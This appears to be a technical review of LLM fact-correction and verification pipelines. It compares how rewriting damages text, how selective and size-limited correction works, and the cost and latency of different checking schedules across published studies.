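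Corruption can make up a larger share of a stronger model's losses because the model deletes less. If these shares also hold for the total losses in the table, GPT-4o lost about 60 points to deletion and 25 to corruption, while Opus lost about 7 and 20. Opus deleted far less than GPT-4o but corrupted nearly as much. Corruption is harder to notice because the document doesn't get shorter. The contrast between models may be smaller than it appears from the counts, because if a model drops one entry and invents another, the count stays the same and the whole loss appears as corruption. When the researchers classified individual failures by type instead, deletion's share ranged only from 28% to 43% across models.

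Mohamed and colleagues found a similar drift in smaller models (7 to 9 billion parameters) over 100 rounds of translation. By the tenth round, the news item about the slabs described a bus that had been fined $50,000. By the fiftieth, the bus was receiving compensation and there had been an explosion. Accuracy relative to the original fell slowly when the other language was French and fastest when it was Thai. In chains that mixed several languages and models, only 5% to 8% of the claims still matched the original after ten rounds. Having the models repeatedly rephrase English text also distorted it.

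### How far this applies to fact correction

Neither experiment included a verifier or errors to correct, so they show only what rewriting can do to text that should have stayed the same. Several of Laban and colleagues' results suggest that a fact-correction loop would do less damage. Most answers are short, and with documents of about 1,000 tokens, GPT-5.4 preserved 91.4% after 20 edits, compared with 59.9% at 10,000 tokens. A correction loop also repeats one kind of task, and GPT-5.4 preserved 87.1% when it repeated the same pair of edits, compared with 66.9% when it rotated through different ones. Most corrections are local, and local changes were easier than restructuring a document.

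Some pipelines resemble the experiments more closely than others. SERC splits its draft up and rewrites every sentence, so a single pass exposes the whole text to changes. A pipeline that edits only one sentence exposes much less, provided it leaves the rest alone. The newest models in Laban and colleagues' tests date from early 2026, and scores had been rising quickly, from 14.7% for GPT-4o to 71.5% for GPT-5.4, which came 16 months later.

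The damage was also concentrated in a few edits. Round trips that lost at least ten points accounted for 80% or more of the total loss for every model, and half of Opus's runs had no such failure. A pipeline that compared the text before and after each edit could therefore catch much of the damage, even without knowing which version was right.

### Correcting only what the verifier flags

The most common safeguard is to correct only the claims that the verifier rejects. Li and Flanigan measured its effect in RAC by comparing a version that sent every claim through the correction step with one that sent only the claims the verifier had judged false. Each model checked and corrected its own biographies. The table gives their FActScores, first for drafts written from memory and then for drafts written with search results in the prompt.

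| Model | Draft from memory | Correct everything | Correct flagged claims | Draft with search | Correct everything | Correct flagged claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 48.7 | 79.8 | 50.4 | 90.2 | 81.4 | 90.7 |
| Llama-3-8B | 51.1 | 76.7 | 54.8 | 91.0 | 89.4 | 91.0 |
| Mistral-7B | 49.8 | 80.0 | 53.0 | 90.3 | 90.5 | 90.8 |
| GPT-3.5 | 78.9 | 88.2 | 88.0 | 93.4 | 93.0 | 93.6 |

With the better drafts, correcting only flagged claims prevented a loss of nearly nine points for Llama-2 but made little difference for the other models, and it raised scores by at most half a point. With the weak drafts, it blocked most of the benefit of correction, because the small models failed to flag many of their own errors. Using GPT-3.5 to check and correct the Llama and Mistral drafts considerably narrowed the gap between correcting flagged claims and correcting everything. For Llama-3,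 the scores were then 73.3 and 82.6, respectively. A selective pipeline therefore needs a good verifier most when the drafts are poor.

Methods that edit more freely can harm good drafts. On biographies that GPT-3.5 wrote with search, RARR lowered the FActScore from 93.4 to 85.5 and CRITIC lowered it to 92.0, while RAC raised it to 93.7. RARR, CRITIC and EVER all made search-based TruthfulQA answers worse by Li and Flanigan's main measure, while RAC improved them from 67.2% to 70.4%. Li and Flanigan reran the competing methods themselves, and FActScore doesn't show how many true facts each method removed.

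### Limiting the size of an edit

Another safeguard rejects a rewrite that changes too much. Zhao, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *MEDICO*, use nearly the same preservation score as RARR:

$$\text{preservation}(o,o') = \max\left(1-\frac{\text{Lev}(o,o')}{\text{length}(o)},\,0\right)$$

Here $o$ is the text before correction and $o'$ is the text after. $\text{Lev}$, the Levenshtein distance, is the smallest number of single-character insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn one into the other. The system runs up to five rounds of correction and rejects any version that scores below a chosen limit.

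In one of their examples, the system corrects the year in "Kurt Weill passed away in 1955." to 1950. One character out of 31 changes, so the score is 0.97. Changing a correct 1950 to 1955 would score the same. Shortening the wrong answer to "1950" would also be correct, but this takes 28 edits and scores 0.10. The limit can therefore stop a rewriter from replacing or shortening a whole passage, but not from changing a correct number to a wrong one. In the cardiology study, 25 of the 59 distinct hallucinations in the drafts were wrong numbers, so a harmful edit in such fields may be only a character or two long. Zhao and colleagues warn that the score compares characters, not meaning.

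Their detector approved 7.2% of the wrong answers before correction and 97% to 98% after four rounds with the combined evidence. A fifth round added nothing. But they tested correction only on wrong answers, reasoning that right ones need none, so the results can't show how often the system would damage a right answer or whether the limit would prevent it.

Laban and colleagues tested a more direct way to keep edits small by giving the model tools for changing parts of a file, but GPT-5.4 preserved less of the content with the tools (68.3%) than without them (71.5%). It still wrote out whole files for about half of its changes, and the tool set-up was basic, so a better design might give a different result. Reducing the rewriter's randomness is simpler. In Mohamed and colleagues' French translations, a temperature close to zero, which makes a model choose its most likely words, limited the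 loss of accuracy to a slight drop in the first two rounds. Stricter instructions to preserve the text also helped.

### Checking the edit before accepting it

Mulakkayala and colleagues' pipeline has a "do-no-harm" gate. Before accepting a new version of a claim, the gate checks it for numbers, dates and names that aren't in the source and has the verifier judge the claim again. The gate accepted 913 of the 1,686 versions the rewriting model proposed. The researchers didn't run the pipeline without the gate, so it isn't known how many of the 773 rejected versions were bad.

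The gate guards against new errors but does little to protect claims that were already right. It also let through the sentence about the menu, because any sentence copied from the source is supported by it. To catch that mistake, the gate would have to check that the new text still answers the same point as the old. When the gate rejected every new version of a claim, the pipeline deleted the claim, so a true claim could disappear if the verifier flagged it by mistake and then rejected all the rewrites.

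Some systems accept corrections without checking them again. *Compile, Don't Memorize* (Qi, Hu and colleagues, 2026) describes a pipeline that turns the rules in a long document into a checklist and small programs that test the answer. It corrects an answer only if the programs detect at least two violations. It then prompts the model for minimal local edits and keeps the draft if the model returns nothing. Kimi K2.5 met every requirement in 406 of 1,899 answers with the correction step and 382 without it.

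Corrections ran on about 62% of the tasks, or nearly 1,200, and produced a net gain of 24 correct answers. The pipeline accepts any correction that isn't empty and doesn't run the programs on it again, so nothing prevents a correction from silently breaking a correct answer, though Qi and colleagues write that this can never happen. The pipeline may have fixed many more than 24 answers and broken some. Running the programs a second time would require no model calls and would let the pipeline return to the draft when a correction made it worse, much as reasoning loops can return to the first answer.

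### Keeping the original when the evidence is weak

A pipeline can also decline to act unless the case against a claim is strong. RAC does this by keeping claims that the search results don't mention. The RAGTruth study allows a rough estimate of the benefit, because its verifier gave each claim a probability of being supported and the pipeline repaired those below 0.50. The researchers also reported what other thresholds would have flagged:

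| Repair if support is below | Unsupported claims flagged | Other claims flagged | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 952 | 1,098 | 46% |
| 0.50 | 1,035 | 1,549 | 40% |
| 0.90 | 1,098 | 2,217 | 33% |

Lowering the threshold from 0.50 to 0.10 would spare 451 claims that the annotators had accepted and miss 83 more errors, which is more than five accepted claims spared for each additional error missed. Raising it to 0.90 would catch 63 more errors but flag 668 more accepted claims. Even at 0.10, more than half of the flagged claims were ones the annotators had accepted, so a lower threshold reduces the damage but does not make automatic deletion safe.

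The best threshold also depends on the task. The verifier's median support probability was 0.97 for claims in summaries but 0.56 for claims in answers to questions. With a threshold of 0.50 for both, the pipeline sent 34% of the claims in summaries and 50% of those in answers for repair. Setting a separate threshold for each task, using a sample labelled by people, would keep the pipeline from sending claims for repair just because the verifier is generally less certain about that kind of text.

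## Token cost, delay and selective checking

The operator of a pipeline pays for every token the models read or write, but the user waits only for the steps that must run one after another. Two pipelines can therefore use the same number of tokens but differ greatly in delay.

### Formulas for cost and delay

The earlier counts of model calls and searches turn into a cost when each operation has a price *K*. With *n*, *c*, *g*, *v* and *r* again standing for claims, coverage, claims per search, votes and rounds,

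$$\text{cost} = K_{\text{draft}} + r\left(K_{\text{split}} + \frac{cn}{g}K_{\text{search}} + cnv\,K_{\text{verdict}} + K_{\text{rewrite}}\right)$$

For the delay, let *T* be the time that one operation takes and *p* the number of calls that can run at once:

$$\text{delay} = T_{\text{draft}} + r\left(T_{\text{split}} + \left\lceil\frac{cn}{gp}\right\rceil T_{\text{search}} + \left\lceil\frac{cnv}{p}\right\rceil T_{\text{verdict}} + T_{\text{rewrite}}\right)$$

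The brackets mean rounding up, because a half-full batch takes as long as a full one.

When checks can run in parallel, checking more claims adds mainly tokens, while extra rounds add both tokens and delay. For example, 24 checks of 3 seconds each take 72 seconds one after another, 9 seconds with a limit of eight at a time, and 3 seconds if all run at once. The number of tokens is the same in each case. Three votes on each claim triple the tokens spent on verdicts but still take 3 seconds if all 72 calls can run at once. More rounds always take longer because a rewrite has to wait for the verdicts and the next check has to wait for the rewrite. Three rounds of a 3-second check and a 5-second rewrite take 24 seconds, however many calls the system can run at once.

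The formula uses the same time for every call, but a batch takes as long as its slowest call. If one check in 20 takes 10 seconds instead of 3, a batch of 24 has a 71% chance of taking 10 seconds. A pipeline can set a deadline, but it then needs a rule for handling claims it hasn't checked in time.

Prompt caching can make parallel checks cheaper, because some providers charge less for the opening part of a prompt if they have recently processed the same text. Suppose the prompts for 24 verdicts begin with the same 5,000 tokens of evidence, and cached text costs a fifth of the normal price. If every prompt after the first uses the cache, the evidence costs as much as 28,000 ordinary tokens instead of 120,000. A pipeline that searches separately for every claim has little shared evidence to cache, which is a further reason to let several claims share a search. Caching may also add delay, because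 one call has to process the evidence before the others can reuse it.

### Whether checking everything is impractical

Kim and colleagues describe even SERC, which searches only once per sentence, as better suited to offline use. If they are right, checking every claim separately would be impractical for most live systems. However, checking often costs little money. Singh and Pawar's program-based gates cost almost nothing to run, although they needed reference values. The cardiology project cost an average of about 2.7 cents for each of its 1,920 pipeline runs. That amount per question would be negligible for a hospital, but a free chatbot giving a million answers a day would spend $27,000 a day, which could well be too much.

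Delay is the more serious obstacle, and it depends heavily on the order in which a pipeline runs its steps. Li and Flanigan measured the delay of four correction methods on biographies, relative to an uncorrected draft written with search results. The lower figures for CRITIC and EVER come from versions that used the same retrieved documents and model as RAC.

| Method | Delay | Tokens |
|---|---|---|
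| RAC | 3.9 times | 3 times |
| CRITIC | 8.1 to 10 times | 21 times |
| RARR | 70 times | 21 times |
| EVER | 98 to 150 times | 13 times |

RARR used as many tokens as CRITIC but took at least seven times as long. EVER used fewer tokens than either but was the slowest method. Li and Flanigan ran the older methods with as much parallel processing as their designs allow, so the remaining delay comes mostly from steps that must run in sequence, such as RARR's successive edits and EVER's sentence-by-sentence corrections. If a draft takes 5 seconds, the latency ratios imply about 20 seconds for RAC, nearly 6 minutes for RARR and between 8 and 13 minutes for EVER.

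RAC is faster because it makes a single pass and reuses the documents retrieved for the draft, if there are any, instead of searching again. It still checks every claim, which is evidence that full coverage doesn't have to be slow.

Whether the slower methods are worth the wait depends on the draft. When GPT-4o wrote biographies from memory, RAC and EVER both raised the FActScore from 90.6 to 94.7. When it wrote them with search results, EVER raised the score from 92.7 to 96.5, while RAC reached only 92.9. RAC's change is well within the margin of error, so RAC nearly quadrupled the delay on these better drafts for no clear gain. RAC also relies on one search, which can return incorrect results. In an audit of 100 of its answers to TruthfulQA questions, 10 had gone wrong at some stage, four of them because of incorrect search results, the most common cause.

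A pipeline can be slow even when it uses few tokens. In *Opt-Verifier* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), GPT-4o-mini turned word problems into mathematical models that a solver can optimise, for example to find the largest flow of water through a network of reservoirs. One agent translates the finished model back into a description of its structure, and another compares that description with the original problem. Two more agents put the solver's answer into words and judge whether it makes sense. A last agent revises the model using their comments.

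The whole process averaged about nine calls and 5,300 to 7,400 tokens per problem, less than a fifth of the tokens SERC used for a biography with Llama. It still took 53 to 68 seconds, or 6 to 7 seconds per call including the solver's time, because most calls need the output of an earlier one. On a set of industrial problems, the share solved rose from 24% with a plain prompt to 45%. The checks therefore seem worth a minute for planning work, but a minute would be too long for most people in a chat window.

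The measurements by Li and Flanigan and by Liu and colleagues come from benchmark runs. A service with many users also has queues and limits on simultaneous calls, so *p* can be much smaller than the number of claims, which brings back delays that parallel calls had removed. These delays matter little for offline work, such as checking a report overnight, and exhaustive checking is practical there at the prices above. For live use, the better objection is to long sequences of dependent calls.

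### How the best checking interval varies

The case for checking less often is stronger in systems that generate many candidate solutions, because each check may also involve writing alternatives. Most research on this concerns mathematics. In best-of-N, a model writes *N* complete solutions and a verifier picks one. In beam search, the verifier scores partial solutions after every step, and the model continues only the best ones.

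Chen, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Optimal Verification Granularity for Compute-Efficient Test-Time Scaling*, built VG-Search to cover the range between these two methods. It keeps the $B_1$ highest-scoring partial solutions and extends each by $m-1$ steps without checking. It then writes $B_2$ versions of the next step for each, scores them all and repeats. With $m=1$ this is ordinary beam search, and when $m$ equals the length of a solution it becomes best-of-N. The amount of computation is roughly

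$$C = 2B_1\,\frac{L}{m}\left[\,T\,(m-1+B_2)\,P_g + \alpha\,B_2\,P_v\,\right]$$

where $L$ is the number of steps in a solution, $T$ the number of tokens per step, $P_g$ and $P_v$ the sizes of the generating model and the verifier, and $\alpha$ a constant for the verifier.

Suppose a solution has 12 steps and the model writes four versions of each checked step. For every solution it keeps, checking every step requires 48 generated steps and 48 verdicts, while checking every third step requires 24 generated steps and 16 verdicts. The longer interval cuts verdicts by two-thirds, but most of the saving in computation comes from writing half as much text, because generation uses more computation than checking. A fact-checker that judges a finished draft has no alternative versions to cut, so these percentages won't carry over to it.

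The best interval depended on the generating model. Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the strongest of the three, did best with a check every three steps, where its peak score was about four points higher than with a check at every step. The 1.5-billion-parameter version, paired with a larger verifier, did best with a check every two steps and worse with one every four steps. Llama-3.2-3B, which has no special training in mathematics, did best with a check at every step.

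Verifier size also mattered. With plenty of computation, a 7-billion-parameter verifier used at every second step reached higher peak performance than a 1.5-billion-parameter one used at every step, but with little computation the larger verifier did poorly. This agrees with the earlier finding that one strong verdict can be more useful than several weak ones, but only if the budget also allows enough solutions to be generated.

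Harder problems generally needed more frequent checks, but the hardest in the study, from the American competition AIME, often had better results with fewer. Chen and colleagues suggest that these problems benefit from a wider search, or that the verifier's scores for single steps are less reliable on them. If the second explanation is right, harder problems need more frequent checks only as long as the verifier can still detect a bad step.

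They then chose the interval for each difficulty level using 250 separate problems. With 64 solutions per problem, this scored 90.1% on a 500-problem test, compared with 87.0% for beam search, and needed about half the computation. DVTS, a more varied form of beam search, scored 89.2%, which is only four or five problems fewer, so the saving in computation is the firmer result. The method used the difficulty labels that came with the problems, whereas a deployed system would have to estimate difficulty itself.

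### A disagreement about larger budgets

Chen and colleagues found that larger budgets favour less frequent checks. Krasniqi, Vejsiu and Dervishi (2026) reach the opposite conclusion in *Granularity-Regulated Adaptive Computational Efficiency for Optimal Verification in Test-Time Scaling*. Their framework, GRACE, writes complete solutions, scores each one and returns the best. Finer scoring uses more compute per solution, so a fixed budget allows fewer solutions.

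An example shows why a larger budget could then favour finer checks. Suppose each solution uses 1.1 units with coarse scoring or 1.6 with fine scoring, and has a 20% chance of being right. A budget of 8 units allows seven solutions with coarse scoring or five with fine scoring. The chance that at least one is right is 79% with seven and 67% with five, so fine scoring must be much better at selecting the right solution to compensate. A budget of 80 units allows 72 solutions or 50, and either set almost certainly contains a right one, so only the quality of the selection matters. In VG-Search, by contrast, frequent checks also discard unfinished solutions, some of which might have turned out right, and a larger budget reduces the need to discard them early.

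The mathematics of GRACE is less convincing than this intuition. Its chance of selecting a right answer from $N$ solutions is

$$F = 1-(1-\delta)^N\,(1-P_{\text{sel}})$$

where $\delta$ is the chance that a single solution is right and $P_{\text{sel}}$ the chance that the verifier identifies a right one. With five solutions and $\delta=0.2$, a right one exists only 67% of the time, so no verifier can do better than that. The formula gives 67% for a verifier that never identifies a right answer and 84% for one that does so half the time. Krasniqi and colleagues also call $\delta$ "difficulty", although a high value means an easy problem. They conclude that harder problems should switch to fine checking at lower budgets, but by their own definition, the formula implies the reverse.

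Their measurements with Qwen2.5-7B are more useful. The table gives accuracy on easy and hard problems with 4 or 32 candidate solutions.

| Checking | Easy, 4 | Hard, 4 | Easy, 32 | Hard, 32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Final solution only | 88.3% | 41.2% | 89.7% | 55.4% |
| Every step | 85.7% | 43.8% | 87.4% | 63.1% |
| Interval chosen per problem | 88.1% | 45.3% | 90.2% | 65.9% |

Krasniqi and colleagues write that checking every step wins at the higher budget for both easy and hard problems, but it was actually 2.3 points worse on the easy ones. A larger budget strengthened the case for frequent checks only on hard problems. In both papers, apart from Chen and colleagues' AIME result, harder problems benefited from denser checking. The papers don't support a general rule about budgets, so a designer would need to measure the budget's effect on the actual pipeline.

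### Checking only the doubtful steps

Checking at a fixed interval uses as much compute on routine steps as on risky ones. *SWE-VERIFIER* (Zou, Chennareddy and colleagues, 2026) instead uses a small model to decide which steps need closer checking in coding agents, which fix software by reading files, editing them and running tests. The agent proposes an action, and the verifier, a version of Qwen3.5-4B, scores it. If the score is below a threshold, the agent proposes alternatives and the verifier chooses among all the candidates. Otherwise, the agent goes ahead with the original action.

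To train the verifier, the researchers took successful runs by Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 and had stronger and weaker models propose other actions at points in those runs. They executed these actions to see what happened, then had GPT-5.6 score them. The verifier, a small model, learned from 30,000 such scores.

Their cost formula starts from an ordinary run, which costs $x$ for input and $y$ for output. With $k$ candidates at a share $c$ of the steps, the cost becomes

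$$C \approx (1-z)\left\{x\,[1+\alpha c(k-1)] + y\,[1+c(k-1)] + c\,(x+\beta y)\right\} + C_{\text{gate}}$$

Here $z$ is the fraction by which better decisions shorten the run, $\alpha$ is the price of cached input relative to normal input, $\beta$ is the verifier's output cost relative to the agent's, and $C_{\text{gate}}$ is the cost of deciding which steps to examine. The first two terms are the cost of the agent's proposals, and the third is the cost of judging them.

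The table applies this formula to three candidates, assuming that input costs four times as much as output over a run, $\alpha=0.2$, $\beta=2$ and the gate is free. Costs are relative to a run without checks and assume that checking does not shorten the run. The last two columns show how much shorter the run would have to be to offset the cost of the checks.

| Steps examined | Cost, agent judges itself | Cost, free verifier | Break-even, agent judges itself | Break-even, free verifier |
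|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1.10 | 1.04 | 9% | 3% |
| 15% | 1.29 | 1.11 | 22% | 10% |
| 50% | 1.96 | 1.36 | 49% | 26% |
| 100% | 2.92 | 1.72 | 66% | 42% |

The largest reduction in the main tests was 19%, so checking every step never recovered its cost. Discounts on cached input make self-checking relatively more expensive, because the ordinary run benefits more from them.

Zou and colleagues tested the system on 500 software tasks with two agents, MiniMax-M2.7 and DeepSeek-V4-Flash.

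| Checking | MiniMax solved | Cost | DeepSeek solved | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75.5% | 1.00 | 72.6% | 1.00 |
| Every step, by the agent itself | 75.3% | 3.35 | 72.7% | 3.99 |
| Every step, by the untrained small model | 76.4% | 2.26 | 72.5% | 2.03 |
| Selected steps, by the untrained small model | 76.9% | 1.20 | 73.6% | 1.17 |
| Selected steps, by the trained small model | 77.2% | 1.09 | 74.3% | 1.13 |
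| Three complete runs, agent picks one | 75.9% | 3.50 | 74.3% | 4.19 |

The best trained version checked 3.4% of MiniMax's steps and 3.6% of DeepSeek's. With it, MiniMax solved about nine more of the 500 tasks. Each extra task solved added the cost of roughly five ordinary runs, compared with about 135 when the untrained model checked every step. The gain isn't large relative to the 1.4-point spread in MiniMax's results without checks, but a similar gain with DeepSeek, whose actions weren't in the training data, makes it more credible. The cost advantage over checking every step is much too large to be chance.

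Choosing the best of MiniMax's three complete runs every time would have solved 82.2% of the tasks, but MiniMax's own choices solved only 75.9%. More attempts therefore offered plenty of room for improvement, but the verifier missed a correct run in 6.3% of the tasks.

SWE-Verifier's reported costs are somewhat understated because they count the small model as free. That model has to read every proposed action to find the doubtful ones. SWE-Verifier then does the expensive part, writing and comparing alternatives, only for those. A fact-checking pipeline could similarly have a cheap model read every claim and run searches only for the doubtful ones. The cheap model would still add delay if the next step had to wait for it.

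The formula also seems to underestimate the cost of late checks. In a preliminary test, MiniMax compared five candidates only in the final phase of a run, about 4% of the steps. At the prices in the table, the formula predicts that the judging would cost about 5% as much as an ordinary run, but it cost 13%. This is probably because the agent's history grows during the run, so a verifier at the end has to process much more text than one at the average step.

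That closing-phase check solved 76.6% of the tasks, while a check at every fifth step solved 75.0%, slightly fewer than with no checks. Zou and colleagues conclude that the choice of steps to check matters, not just the number. This is plausible, but each figure comes from a single run, and the two results differ by eight tasks. The effect was larger in another preliminary result, where the agent solved only 69% to 70% of the tasks after the researchers told it that a verifier would choose among its proposals and asked for varied ones. The way the agent moved from exploring the code to fixing it also changed, so asking for alternatives may have disrupted the work itself.

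### What the timing of checks changes

In *One-Token Verification for Reasoning Correctness Estimation*, Zhuang, Wang and colleagues (2026) add a special token to a partly written solution, and the model uses its stored internal state to estimate whether the solution is right. The model doesn't have to reread the text, so a check takes about as much computation as writing one more token.

They tried three schedules for reducing 128 candidate solutions to one. The accuracy below is the average for two models, Qwen3-4B and DAPO-Qwen-32B, on two years of AIME problems. The token counts are calculated from the schedules and exclude the tokens needed to finish the last solution. The count in the bottom row is based on an assumed 6,000 tokens per solution.

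| Schedule | Checks | Pauses | Tokens written | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drop the worst every 10 tokens | 8,256 | 127 | 82,550 | 54.1% |
| Drop the lower half every 300 tokens | 254 | 7 | 76,200 | 54.5% |
| Keep only the best at 600 tokens | 128 | 1 | 76,800 | 53.7% |
| Finish all 128 and pick the best | – | – | 768,000 | 59.4% |

The first three schedules produce nearly the same amount of text, so they differ mainly in when they check and discard it. The most frequent schedule made 64 times as many checks as the least frequent and was less than half a point more accurate on average. It was the most accurate of the three for the larger model and the least accurate for the smaller one, in both years.

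The way the verifier learned its scores suggests why the early checks add so little. During training, the target started at 0.5 for every solution and moved in a straight line to 1 if the final answer was right or 0 if it was wrong:

$$\text{target at token } t = 0.5 + (y-0.5)\,\frac{t}{T}$$

where $T$ is the solution's length and $y$ is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. In a solution of 6,000 tokens, the target after 10 tokens is 0.5008 if the answer will be right and 0.4992 if it will be wrong. After 600 tokens, the targets are 0.55 and 0.45. The frequent schedule has already dropped nearly half the candidates by then, most of them on weaker evidence than the single check at 600 tokens would have had.

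The number of pauses would matter more with an ordinary verifier. If the checks at each pause run in parallel and take 3 seconds, the three schedules add about 381, 21 and 3 seconds.

All three schedules cut the generated text by about 90% but lost accuracy. Finishing every solution and picking the best was more accurate in three of the four combinations of model and year. Zhuang and colleagues reached a still higher average accuracy, 68.3%, when they finished all 128 solutions, discarded the lower-scoring half and took a vote among the rest. Discarding candidates early is therefore a poor choice where accuracy matters more than computation.

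### When the signal is wrong

Selective checking needs a signal of where the errors are. In factual text, the signal could be a low confidence score, disagreement between two verifiers, or a type of claim that is often wrong, such as a dose. A good signal saves money and reduces false alarms, because fewer correct claims reach the verifier.

The table compares checking all 1,000 claims in a set, 50 of which are false, with checking only 200. It assumes the verifier described earlier, which catches 86% of false claims and wrongly flags 27% of true ones. The 200 claims are selected using either a good signal, which captures 70% of the false claims, or a misleading one, which captures only 10%.

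| Claims checked | False claims among them | Errors flagged | False alarms | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 1,000 | 50 | 43 | 256 | 14% |
| 200, good signal | 35 | 30 | 45 | 40% |
| 200 at random | 10 | 9 | 51 | 14% |
| 200, misleading signal | 5 | 4 | 53 | 8% |

Compared with checking every claim, using the good signal misses 13 more errors but avoids 211 false alarms. This is probably worthwhile if every flag triggers an automatic rewrite. These figures assume that the verifier is equally accurate on the selected claims, which may be optimistic if the signal selects harder claims.

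The misleading signal is worse than choosing at random. It leaves 45 false claims unchecked, and more votes or a stronger verifier won't find them, because they never reach the verifier. If the signal is the model's own confidence, errors it makes confidently are likely to be missed. SWE-Verifier has a similar weakness. Zou and colleagues warn that it may have inherited the biases of the model that scored its training data and may be less reliable on kinds of failure that were rare in that data.

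Small errors in the signal seem tolerable. Krasniqi and colleagues report that GRACE still beat every fixed interval when its difficulty estimates were off by 30%. Giving every problem the same medium difficulty lowered accuracy from 78.5% to 76.8%, still slightly higher than when every step was checked. But these errors only affected how closely GRACE checked each solution, and every solution still got some check. Errors would do more harm in a pipeline that skips some claims altogether.

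A good signal for choosing which steps to check can also mask a verifier's weakness. On a subset of 202 software tasks, one trained version of SWE-Verifier solved 72.3% when it examined 0.5% of the steps, but only 67.2% when it examined all of them. MiniMax solved 68.5% without any checks. Zou and colleagues suggest that the verifier had learned from clearly different actions, while an agent's own alternatives often differ only slightly. If so, it was better at noticing a bad action than at choosing between similar ones. When they kept the trained model as the gate but had MiniMax choose among the candidates, the share solved rose from 72.0% to 73.3% at one threshold and to 72.6% at another. These gains are smaller than the variation between runs, but the arrangement makes sense because it leaves the expensive model few decisions to make.

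An operator can test the signal by also checking a random sample of the claims the pipeline would skip. In the example above, about 2% of the skipped claims are false with the good signal and 6% with the misleading one. The verifier can't reliably tell these cases apart by itself, because with its false alarms it would flag 28% of the sample in one case and 30% in the other. People would have to judge several hundred sampled claims to measure the difference with any confidence.
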